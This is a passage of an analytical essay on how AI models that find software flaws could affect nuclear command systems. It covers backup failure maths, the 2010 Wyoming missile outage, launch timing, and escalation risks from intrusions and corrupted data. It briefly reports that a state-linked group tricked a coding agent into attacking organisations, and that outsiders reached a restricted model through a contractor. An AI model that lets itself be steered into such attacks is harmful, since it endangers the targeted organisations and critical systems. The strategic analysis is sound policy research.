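There is little sign yet that better models improve these odds. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra avoided detection no more often than its predecessor. But slow maintenance favours the attacker. The Air Force plans missile maintenance weeks or months ahead and needs approval from higher up, so Borja expects known flaws to persist much longer in weapons than in systems that people can update at will.

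### Why backups can fail together

Winter-Levy expects states to run the channels that carry a launch order on different frequencies and with different software, where they use digital technology at all. A flaw in one channel then leaves the others working.

Backups protect much less well against a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several backup systems at once because they share a flaw or a component. Suppose that there are *n* channels, that each fails for its own reasons with probability *r*, and that a shared flaw disables all of them with probability *c*. The probability that every channel fails is

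total failure = c + (1 − c)rⁿ

The first term covers cases in which the shared flaw takes effect. In the rest, all *n* channels must fail separately, which has probability rⁿ. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real network.

| Case | r | n | c | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four channels, no shared flaw | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Four channels, shared flaw possible | 0.1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
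| A fifth channel added | 0.1 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Each channel twice as likely to fail | 0.2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0116 |
| Shared flaw twice as likely | 0.1 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw makes total failure about 100 times as likely. Adding a fifth channel or doubling the failure rate of every channel then changes the risk very little. Shared components and suppliers therefore matter more than the number of separate flaws. A model could find a thousand flaws in one radio system and leave the other channels working, but a single flaw in a cryptographic program that every channel used might stop them all.

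The United States uses one family of satellite terminals, called FAB-T, both on the ground and in aircraft. Borja reports that in 2015 tests, some nuclear emergency messages sent through these terminals arrived corrupted or not at all. Ordinary hardware and software problems caused the failures, and engineers have had a decade to fix them. But the Pentagon's inspector general later found that the programme had not followed some of the procedures for limiting supplier risk. A compromised supplier of equipment like this could put a single flaw into many command posts.

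The shared component can also be a person. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes the American president's sole authority to launch as a possible single point of failure. If an attacker killed the president, no one could order a launch until a successor took over, even if every communication channel still worked.

Shared flaws deserve priority only while *r* is fairly small. With four channels and a 1% chance of a shared flaw, separate failures become the bigger danger once *r* exceeds about 0.32. A model that could break most of the systems it reached might raise *r* above that level.

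Uncertainty about how good a rival's models are also makes it more likely that all the channels fail together, because the same uncertainty applies to each of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *r* is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The average is 0.14, and if four channels failed independently at that rate, all four would fail about 0.04% of the time. The correct probability is about 0.6%, some 16 times higher, because if the rival's models are good, they are good against all four channels.

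Protection against forged orders can also stop genuine ones. Under a rule like the Navy's, a crew might need two of the four channels to deliver the same order. The order then fails if three or more channels fail, and with *r* = 0.1 and no shared flaw, the probability of failure rises from 0.0001 to 0.0037. If Blair's account is right, the Navy made a false order much harder to send but may also have made a genuine one easier to block.

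### The 2010 outage in Wyoming

Shortly before two in the morning on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles. The cause was a poorly seated circuit card rather than an attack. According to Air Force documents that VICE News reviewed, a maintenance worker had installed the new card in one of the base's computers about ten hours earlier. The card came loose, or had never been fully inserted, and left a gap of a sixteenth of an inch.

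Five launch control centres took turns using a shared line to check on the missiles. With the card out of place, one centre "didn't wait to take its turn", an Air Force spokesman said in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Its signals jammed the line for all five. The spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem and switch all 50 missiles to a single centre. Security teams checked the silos by camera, then spent several hours inspecting them in person.

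People still disagree about whether anyone could have fired the missiles. Blair says that the crews could not have, but the Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch (Associated Press, 2010). Both can be right, because an aircraft could have launched the missiles when the ground crews could not. Borja explains that the missiles could still receive orders by radio from an airborne launch control centre, which did not depend on the jammed line. Around 400 other land-based missiles were unaffected, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* argues that the bombers and submarines exist to cover such a loss.

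One loose card stopped all five centres, which looked like separate backups but shared a line. If each had failed independently 10% of the time, all five would have failed together once in 100,000 cases. The aircraft remained available because it used a different route.

The Air Force had similar failures before the 2010 outage, in June and August 1998, and investigators recommended changes to how workers installed the cards. According to the official report on the 2010 outage, the Air Force never carried out some of those recommendations, which might have prevented it. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reports that the same type of part had failed at two other missile sites. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect jamming and hold the cards in place.

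The outage also removed a safeguard against an unauthorised launch. The ground centres normally send a continuous signal that blocks launch commands from the aircraft, but they could not send it during the outage. Borja writes that the crews could not then have stopped someone who managed to imitate the aircraft's command. That person would still have had to produce a command that the missiles accepted, which is very difficult.

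President Obama ordered a review, code-named Red Domino, of the missile force's exposure to hackers. Blair, citing officials involved in the investigation, says it found that hackers could have used internet connections at the silos to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote the review, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The review is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If Blair is right, the flaw was more serious than the loose card, because a backup radio channel would not have restored the guidance systems.

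### Whether a few minutes would be enough

The Wyoming outage lasted longer than the roughly half hour a Russian land-based missile needs to reach the United States. An attacker who could cause the same fault on purpose might therefore keep a squadron's ground crews out of action for the missile's entire flight. To keep the whole land-based force of 2010 from launching, the attacker would have had to do this to nine squadrons at once and also counter the aircraft.

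Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber operation might be most useful for buying time in this way while the attacker carries out a physical strike. The delay would weaken *launch on warning*, a policy of firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before they land. Pimpale describes the steps involved: sensors gather evidence, leaders receive and assess it, an order goes out, crews carry it out, and the missiles fly clear of their silos. An attacker who slows any one of these steps slows the whole response. The response succeeds only if

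response time + delay < flight time of the attacking missiles

Pimpale uses an estimate by the strategists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and decide. Sending the order takes another minute and crews need two more to fire, for a total of 18 minutes. If the attacking missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the defender has 12 minutes to spare. A cyberattack that delays the launch by more than 12 minutes would keep the defender's silo-based missiles on the ground until the warheads arrived.

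Submarines close to the coast could hit even inland targets within about 10 minutes. On these figures the defender would be too late anyway, and a cyberattack would add nothing to the attack on the silos. A cyberattack could matter if the president decided very quickly. Blair estimates that the president would have three to six minutes, while Pixel Envy's *World War Three, by Mistake* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's estimate of about twenty minutes for missiles from Russia and as few as five for missiles from submarines. These are estimates of the time available, and nobody knows whether a president could decide that fast. If one did decide in six minutes, the missiles might just escape a ten-minute attack, but a delay of a minute or two would be enough to leave them in their silos when it arrived.

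An attacker might also kill the leaders to gain time. Pimpale estimates the resulting delay at roughly ten minutes in one passage and at tens of minutes or more in others. Governments do not publish how long it takes to transfer launch authority, so the variation is understandable, but the difference could decide whether the plan works.

A delay of a few minutes would make little difference to submarines at sea, which do not have to fire before the first warheads land. Pimpale thinks an attacker could delay their orders by destroying the fixed radio transmitters and jamming the relay aircraft, whose signal is only about a tenth as powerful. But the attacker would then have to find and sink the submarines before communication resumed, and no one has published an argument that it could do so in minutes. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without a live order, so cutting off communication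 would not necessarily protect the attacker.

A short delay is therefore most dangerous to a country that keeps most of its weapons in places the enemy already knows. According to Pimpale, Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where they are exposed to a surprise attack. The United States may depend less on firing quickly, since a White House official said in 1997 that US policy was to confirm nuclear detonations before retaliating. Pimpale thinks this is probably still the policy, although such an old statement is weak evidence for it.

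Timing would also be difficult for the attacker. A blackout that began too early would warn the defender, who could put forces on alert, while the order might already have gone out if it began too late. The crews in Wyoming knew immediately that something was wrong, though not what. A government that lost contact with all its missiles at the same time would have good reason to suspect an attack.

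### What a large AI lead would change

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could nevertheless help a country disarm its rivals. He expects most of the danger to come from cheaper military hardware. A country building missiles for $1 million each wins the race if intercepting one costs $10 million, but the defence wins if AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000. He argues that by the mid-2030s the country with the best AI might be able to afford enough satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and enough interceptors to stop the few missiles that survived its first strike.

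Hacking supports the other parts of this plan. Pimpale considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but thinks that AI-discovered vulnerabilities could confuse or delay it, or reduce leaders' confidence in it. In his longer essay, he writes that AI influences cyberattacks most directly, and that their success is also the hardest to guarantee. He and Winter-Levy thus largely agree about what a cyberattack could do, but disagree about whether the rest of a first strike could work.

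Pimpale's cost figures leave room for doubt about the tenfold fall in total spending he expects from AI. He cites two rocket companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration. Even if AI made all of that free, total spending would fall by a factor of only about two or three. The rest of the savings would have to come from manufacturing. He argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them, so some further savings are plausible, but technicians and materials would still cost money.

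Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see huge satellite networks and missile defences going up and would have time to respond, often with cheap measures such as decoys and netting over roads. Pimpale replies that a country with better AI could adapt faster than its rivals. Rivals would get no such warning of a software capability, because a government could have a much better model for finding flaws, or a stock of unused exploits, without anything for a satellite to photograph.

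Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that a sufficiently advanced AI might provide a "wonder weapon" for a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own (Mitre, 2025). The enemy's nuclear weapons could still work after such a strike. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, was based on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. Mitre presented the weapon as a possibility that governments should plan for, and offered no evidence that it was close.

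Goldstein and Salib doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. They argue that warheads are fairly simple devices and cannot be hacked directly because they are not on a network. They accept that the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable, but expect governments that saw the danger to harden their forces. Their argument is a reasonable answer to the idea that a superintelligent AI could switch off the weapons. It is less reassuring about command, because even a warhead that cannot be hacked is useless if the launch order never arrives.

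Much stronger models could probably do most of the work in an attack. They might also become much better at avoiding detection, and current test results don't rule this out. Physical separation would still be an obstacle, because someone would have to get malicious code into the isolated system. Redundancy would also still be an obstacle where the channels had nothing important in common.

An attacker could not rehearse the operation, and that would probably be the hardest obstacle to remove. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it. The same doubt would apply to an exploit that nobody had ever tried on its target. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 95% chance of preventing it from launching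 would still face a 5% chance of retaliation with up to 200 warheads.

Winter-Levy and Pimpale worry about a period when one country's AI improves faster than another can adapt. Winter-Levy thinks that even after a sudden breakthrough, the leading country would need time to test its new abilities and work them into its military plans. The defender would also need time. The Air Force knew in 1998 that loose circuit cards could cut off a whole squadron, but it didn't pay for a lasting repair until thirteen years later.

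## Which parts of the network matter most for escalation

A cyberattack that falls far short of disabling a nuclear force can still lead to nuclear use, because governments react to what they think is happening. The danger depends partly on which part of the network the attacker reaches. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that most earlier research overlooked this. Scholars who started from nuclear theory expected cyberattacks to make nuclear war more likely, while those who studied real cyber operations, wargames and surveys found that cyberattacks seldom made a crisis more violent. Schneider thinks the structure of the networks may help explain the disagreement.

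### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

*Deliberate* use is part of a state's strategy, which might be to win a war it would otherwise lose or to frighten its enemy into stopping. A cyberattack could tempt the attacker to use nuclear weapons if it believes it has paralysed its rival, or tempt the victim to use them if it expects to lose control of them soon. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens a pre-emptive strike if its leaders judge a fatal attack on important strategic targets to be "on the horizon".

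*Inadvertent escalation* is nuclear use that results from conventional or cyber operations not meant to provoke it. A leader still orders it, but in response to something the other side did not intend as a nuclear threat.

*Accidental* use happens without any decision by the state to use nuclear weapons, for example because a crew misunderstands an order or a safety mechanism fails. The risk rises when forces are on high alert and when lower commanders have advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances (*pre-delegation*).

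Schneider links deliberate nuclear use to certainty, and inadvertent and accidental use to uncertainty. An attacker has a reason to strike first if it is sure it can paralyse a rival's command system. If it doesn't know what a system is for, it may interfere with a nuclear system by mistake, and the victim may not know how much damage it has suffered.

### How the shape of a network affects the risk

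A *node* is any point in a network, such as a radar, a command post or a bomber. A *pathway* is a route information takes between nodes, and a *hub* is a node with many links to others. A network built around a few hubs is fast and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of it. A network of many small nodes with several pathways between them keeps working as it loses parts, though it costs more and is harder to control.

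Schneider's example of a resilient network is the internet, which can lose a very large number of randomly chosen nodes before it stops working. But it would break up much sooner if an attacker removed its large hubs first. Similarly, if 20 sensors report to one processing centre, a random fault in one of the 21 nodes hits the centre about 5% of the time, while an attacker who knows the layout can aim for it every time.

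Her other question is whether the nuclear network is entangled with conventional forces or separate from them. Combining the two questions gives four cases:

| | Few large hubs, few pathways | Many small nodes, many pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

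An entangled hub is a valuable target in a conventional war, and an attack on it also damages the nuclear system. If an entangled network is spread over many small nodes, no single node is as valuable to an attacker, but the network is so complicated that neither side can easily predict what an intrusion will do, which makes accidents more likely. With separate hubs, an attacker knows exactly which network it is attacking and can expect a large effect, so a first strike looks more promising. A separate network with many nodes has no such attractive target, and the effects of an intrusion are easier to predict.

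These hypotheses are drawn from network theory, and they can't be tested against real cases because no cyberattack has been followed by nuclear use. The table also doesn't show how the total danger compares between cells. For example, a state that separated its nuclear hubs from its conventional ones might reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation but make a deliberate attack more attractive. Real command systems fall into several cells at once because their parts are structured differently.

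### Sensors and the centres that process their data

For most of the nuclear age, missile warning depended on a few satellites that rarely supported conventional forces. Losing one would have badly weakened that warning, but an enemy fighting a conventional war had little reason to attack it. Today there are more sensors, and they often support both nuclear and conventional forces.

An attack on one of these sensors would achieve little. To blind the whole network, an attacker would need to break into many different devices, each with its own flaw and way in. Software that compares the sensors' readings can also discard any that doesn't match the others. Schneider notes two exceptions, which are when a sensor is the only source of a certain kind of warning and when a state has bought many sensors from the same company.

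A small number of processing centres are hubs for the data from all these sensors. The most capable states could probably cut a centre's electricity or cooling. But a centre should have generators and manual backups, so the effect would be brief and would help only an attacker ready to strike immediately, which favours deliberate use. Tampering with the fibre-optic cables and encrypted radio links that serve the centre is harder and often requires physical access.

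A successful attack on a processing centre could blind a government just before a nuclear first strike. The same centre may also guide conventional operations, so an enemy with no nuclear plans would have reason to attack it too. Schneider therefore sees incentives for both deliberate use and inadvertent escalation.

### Weapons and the vehicles that carry them

Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War to fewer, more expensive missiles, aircraft and submarines. France, for example, has only submarines and aircraft to deliver its nuclear weapons. A flaw that affected how all its nuclear aircraft received orders or navigated would put one of the two at risk.

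An attacker could gain far more from a flaw in a computer chip or navigation device shared by many weapons than from disabling a single bomber. Schneider considers this kind of attack the greatest incentive for deliberate nuclear use in this part of the network. An attacker who trusted such a flaw might risk a first strike, believing the other side's weapons would fail. But planting the flaw would require infiltrating the supply chain years in advance. Schneider cites a 2018 Bloomberg story about tiny chips hidden in American companies' servers, but the companies denied it, so it is weak evidence that anyone has managed this.

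She is more concerned about inadvertent and accidental use. Many aircraft and some missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and because a state has few of them, an enemy gains a lot by disabling even one. The enemy may intend only to stop a conventional raid, but if the aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons and its navigation or data links suddenly fail, the crew may have little time to decide whether the failure means a nuclear attack has begun. Locks and codes would prevent many crews from using their weapons without an order, so this danger is greatest where a state has removed the locks or pre-delegated authority.

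### Command posts and communication links

Command posts are few and have limited connections, so they are fragile whether or not they use digital technology. These limits are partly deliberate, because letting more places issue a launch order would make an authorized launch more reliable but an unauthorized or accidental one more likely.

Schneider considers the communications links that carry orders to nuclear forces the hardest cyber targets and the most dangerous. An attacker would have to tap cables on enemy territory or intercept encrypted radio or satellite signals from within line of sight. A successful attack might cut the whole force off from orders, which would create a stronger incentive for deliberate nuclear use than an attack on any other part of the network.

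Communication links vary in how easy they are to attack. Radio relays often move with an aircraft or submarine, and an attacker has to be within range. Satellite links are somewhat easier to attack because their ground stations stay in one place. Cables on land are the most secure because someone has to reach them physically, while undersea cables are more exposed. An attack on one link is unlikely to cut off the whole force, because messages travel by several routes, but it could confuse the people at either end and make accidental use more likely. If the link also carries traffic for conventional forces, an attack on it could cause inadvertent escalation.

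### Why corrupted data may be worse than a blank screen

Schneider considers attacks that corrupt data more likely and more dangerous than attacks that disable equipment. Military sensors and receivers collect radio signals, so an attacker may be able to send them harmful signals without entering the building. The software that combines the signals is complicated, and its operators may not fully understand how it reaches its results. Operators who discover that one reading is false may stop trusting all the others.

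A disabled machine is easier to deal with than one that gives false data, because people notice that it has stopped and can switch to a backup. A backup that receives the same false data will repeat the error. James Acton's 2020 paper *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* gives the example of Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant while showing the operators reassuring readings. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers cyber weapons unmatched in their ability to manipulate the information leaders use to make decisions. Shanahan warns that adding AI to nuclear command could create false confidence in that information.

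The possibility of corruption makes even true data less useful. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that during a crisis an officer thinks there is a 1% chance that an attack is under way, and then sees that the warning screens are clear. If the system misses only 1% of attacks, the clear screens lower that chance to about 0.01%. Now suppose the officer believes that an attacker would have a 50% chance of blanking the screens. The system would then fail to show about half of all attacks, and the same clear screens would lower the chance only to about 0.5%, which is some 50 times higher.

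False data could also come from outside the conflict. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which one state fakes a video of a second state's commanders planning a pre-emptive strike on a third. It leaks the video into the third state's intelligence system, and the third state escalates in response.

There are reasons to doubt that false data would lead to a launch. Schneider herself expects a network with many sensors to catch isolated errors, so an attacker would probably have to corrupt the data at a hub, after the software had compared the readings. Her wargames and the history of false alarms also suggest that people are very cautious about acting on a nuclear warning. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) recounts how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base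 in Minnesota set off intruder alarms across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin sounded the alarm for the start of a war by mistake, and an officer realised this before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. But an adversary who designed a false warning would try to remove the clues that gave this accidental one away.

Schneider describes the likely result of corrupted data as accidental use. But by her own definition, a president who orders a launch because of a false warning has made a choice, so "inadvertent escalation" is often the more accurate term. The difference matters because locks, codes and two-person rules can prevent an accident but do not stop a valid order given for a mistaken reason.

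### A conventional attack that looks like a nuclear one

American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also help defences intercept conventional ones. Russian radars that warn of a nuclear attack also track objects in space, which could help Russia attack satellites. China's air-defence radars protect both its nuclear and its conventional forces. An enemy fighting a purely conventional war might have good reason to attack any of these systems.

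Acton described how this could go wrong in the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018), a policy brief about non-nuclear attacks of all kinds. His 2020 essay applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. A cyber version of his scenario might go like this:

1. Russia and the United States are fighting a conventional war in Europe, and American defences are shooting down many of Russia's conventional missiles.
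2. Russia breaks into the American early-warning system to degrade the data that the defences use. Its only aim is to get more conventional missiles through.
3. American operators discover the intrusion. The system they are protecting also guides the defences that would try to stop a small nuclear attack on the United States.
4. They cannot quickly work out what the malicious code is for. Officials in Washington conclude that Russia may be clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike.
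5. The United States threatens to use nuclear weapons, or attacks targets deep inside Russia to protect its remaining satellites. Russia now fears for its own nuclear forces.

Acton calls the mistake in the fourth step "misinterpreted warning". Even without that mistake, the United States might feel pressure to act. American strategy aims to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying some of the enemy's weapons and intercepting others, which requires working sensors. If those sensors were failing, officials might fear that they would be unable to limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. Acton thinks the United States could respond with nuclear weapons, but considers threats and conventional strikes more likely.

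China and Russia, by contrast, fear that the United States might disarm them. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, explain that either country might respond to an American attack on a dual-use system by dispersing its mobile missiles to protect them, which the United States might mistake for preparation to fire. Chinese analysts seem particularly worried about intrusions into their nuclear command system. Some Russian experts consider their country's system too isolated to hack, but another called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

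Cyber operations make such mistakes more likely than satellites or spy planes do. A government rarely learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but if it finds spying software in its command network, it knows that some of its defences have failed. The software might also be able to do damage, and if not, the intruder could use the same flaw to install malware that can. Malware aimed at a conventional network can also spread into a nuclear one by accident.

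The victim may even blame the wrong country. In February 1998 the United States discovered intruders in its military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq. According to Acton, White House official Richard Clarke said people "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers, some of them American.

The historical record is more reassuring. A Cato Institute analysis finds that cyber operations to date have not been escalatory, though it warns that more aggressive American policies could change this. Russia's war in Ukraine has involved many cyberattacks but no nuclear use. However, there is no public case of a nuclear power finding an intruder in its command system while fighting another nuclear power, so the record is limited evidence about Acton's scenario. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined Chinese and American leaders' views and how both countries organise their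 cyber operations. It concluded, cautiously but probably correctly, that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis between them "cannot be dismissed".

### What automated discovery changes

Neither Schneider nor Acton considers AI models that find software flaws on their own, so the effect of such models on their arguments mostly has to be inferred. The targets Schneider considers hardest to attack would probably remain so, because the main obstacle is physical access.

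Her argument about sensors is weaker. It assumes that an attacker needs a separate exploit and a separate way in for each type of sensor. Suppose there are five types, and the attacker has a 30% chance of finding a usable exploit for each and a 30% chance of getting access to each. If all these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds against all five about once in 170,000 attempts. An AI model that raises the chance of finding each exploit to 90% improves this to about once in 700. The attack is then about 240 times more likely to succeed, but it would still almost always fail because access remains difficult.

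AI models would probably make the most difference in dual-use systems. These are more likely than purely nuclear systems to use commercial software and connect to other networks, and armed forces already have conventional military reasons to hack them. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that systems like Mythos will change military hacking from occasional intrusions to persistent access. Published tests have not shown models finding thousands of flaws across command networks, as the article describes, but cheaper exploits do make it easier to keep access to many systems at once.

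More intrusions give a government more opportunities to misread one. If there are *N* intrusions and each has a probability *q* of being discovered in a crisis and mistaken for nuclear preparation, the chance of at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each intrusion has a 1% chance of causing a dangerous misunderstanding, the chance of at least one is about 10% for 10 intrusions and 63% for 100. These figures treat intrusions as independent, which real ones are not, and most such misunderstandings would presumably end in threats or a higher alert rather than nuclear use. But an attacker who wants to disable a nuclear force has to succeed at nearly every step, whereas a single discovered intrusion could cause a dangerous misunderstanding. This is the main reason to think that automated discovery of vulnerabilities raises the risk of inadvertent escalation more than the risk of a successful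 disarming attack.

Johnson and Krabill reached a similar conclusion in 2020, before models could do this work. They expected AI-assisted cyber weapons to worsen inadvertent and accidental escalation in particular, partly because automation would reduce the skill and labour needed to find weaknesses. Open-weight models also make attacks harder to attribute, since more states and groups could break into a dual-use system during a crisis they are not part of.

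Several things could limit the risk. Governments that find malware every week may start to treat it as routine, which would lower *q*. They may also forbid their own hackers to enter systems with a nuclear role, however easy that becomes, but they would first have to know which systems those are. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that a shift in the balance towards cyber defence would reduce the danger to dual-use systems. Better detection would help most in peacetime, when a government has time to study what it finds. During a war, it could reveal more intrusions than anyone has time to explain.

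## How a civilian model can make a deterrent look vulnerable

A government can come to doubt its nuclear command system, even if nobody has tampered with it, because a company in a rival country has shown what its new model can do. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out in the 80,000 Hours interview that deterrence depends on beliefs. Even while the system works perfectly, its owner may lose confidence that its order would get through, and the rival may become confident that it would not.

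### From a product launch to a nuclear worry

Suppose a company announces a general-purpose model that finds serious flaws in well-tested software. An official in a rival nuclear state might reason like this:

1. Software that experts have examined for decades can still contain serious flaws, and a machine can now find them.
2. The government of the company's home country could obtain this model or a similar one.
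3. Outsiders cannot see whether that government has used the model against nuclear systems.
4. The official's own government cannot prove that its command system is free of such flaws.
5. Retaliation might therefore fail, and the rival might know this before the official does.

The first four statements are reasonable, and none requires a hostile act. The fifth follows only as a possibility, and the reasoning doesn't show how likely it is.

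The company's peaceful intentions offer little reassurance because it may have created the ability unintentionally. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that Mythos Preview is "not a cyber-specific model". A government trying to identify which foreign companies might produce such a tool would have to watch every company that trains large models.

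### Who has had access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch members, all based in the United States, including Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations, which the announcement did not name, also received access. Gordon Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*, found OpenAI's absence from the list conspicuous. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, again without naming them. They included suppliers of power, water, communications and hardware.

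A foreign government had reasons to worry about the April announcement. According to Goldstein, 99% of the zero-days the model had found were still unpatched that day, so one American company knew of thousands of usable flaws in software used worldwide. Anthropic also said it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Defense One (2026) quoted a person familiar with several American intelligence agencies, who said the agencies wanted secure code but also wanted "to use AI to find network vulnerabilities".

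Most of the evidence about what those agencies then did comes from anonymous sources. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, was using Mythos Preview. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, whose leaders were calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Axios did not know how the NSA was using the model, but noted that other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems. Reuters repeated the story in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

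In June, Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* summarised a Financial Times story that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it adapt the model. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Neither Axios nor Tom's Hardware connects this work with nuclear command systems.

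A senior NSA official has said publicly that the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), and the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing them. Tom's Hardware reports that an executive order asks companies to give the government their most advanced models 30 days before anyone else gets them. The programme is for testing, but a rival could reasonably see it as giving American intelligence a month of nearly exclusive access to the world's best model.

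The US government has also shown that it can control who uses these models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A foreign analyst might take this as proof of how much power the government has over the company. But the restrictions also disrupted the government's own intelligence work, which suggests that it was not running a well-coordinated secret campaign.

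Governments can also use a foreign company's model without the company's consent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model through a contractor, but this entry is weaker evidence because it is a machine-written summary of news reports.

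The suspicion is mutual. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan doubts that China would give such a model to defenders first, and expects China to use it for espionage. He infers a rival government's behaviour from a general capability, much as a Chinese official might infer what the United States would do.

### What a government cannot see or prove

Nuclear weapons are unusual because a state can show them to its enemies without losing much. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign officers and let satellites photograph its bases. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) points out that an enemy who knows about a missile still can't reliably stop it. The paper argues that this openness helped keep the peace because each side could judge roughly how destructive a war would be.

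A rival can observe almost nothing of a search for software flaws. The search can run in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers, and a programmer who wants to repair a flaw asks the model much the same question as a spy who wants to exploit it. If the Financial Times's sources did not know whether Anthropic's engineers were helping with live operations, the Chinese or Russian government is unlikely to know either.

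The worried government could not settle the matter by inspecting its own equipment. Even a *microcontroller*, a small computer on a single chip, can be in more states than anyone could test. One with only 64 bits of memory has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible states. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and real microcontrollers often have thousands of times more memory. Engineers therefore test only a small sample of states, which can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain.

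*Formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property, can cover all the possibilities at once. Buchanan said in April 2026 that it was still fairly limited in practice, though he expected AI to help extend it. A proof that a program checks launch codes correctly would also not cover anything outside its assumptions, such as a malicious chip or a careless operator.

A government could also fail to notice an intruder already inside its systems. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Iran identified Stuxnet only in 2010, about four years after an early version had apparently entered its enrichment plant. Even the United States acknowledges problems in its command system. Gartzke and Lindsay quote the public summary of a 2015 audit, which found that "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain".

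### How much the news should change a government's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of news should change a belief:

odds after the news = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its command system has a flaw that a model like Mythos Preview could find. It then learns that a foreign model has found old flaws in carefully reviewed software. This is evidence that careful review often misses such flaws, and the government has relied on careful review too. If the news is twice as likely when the command system has such a flaw as when it does not, the odds of a flaw double from 5:95 to 10:95, which is a probability of about 9.5%.

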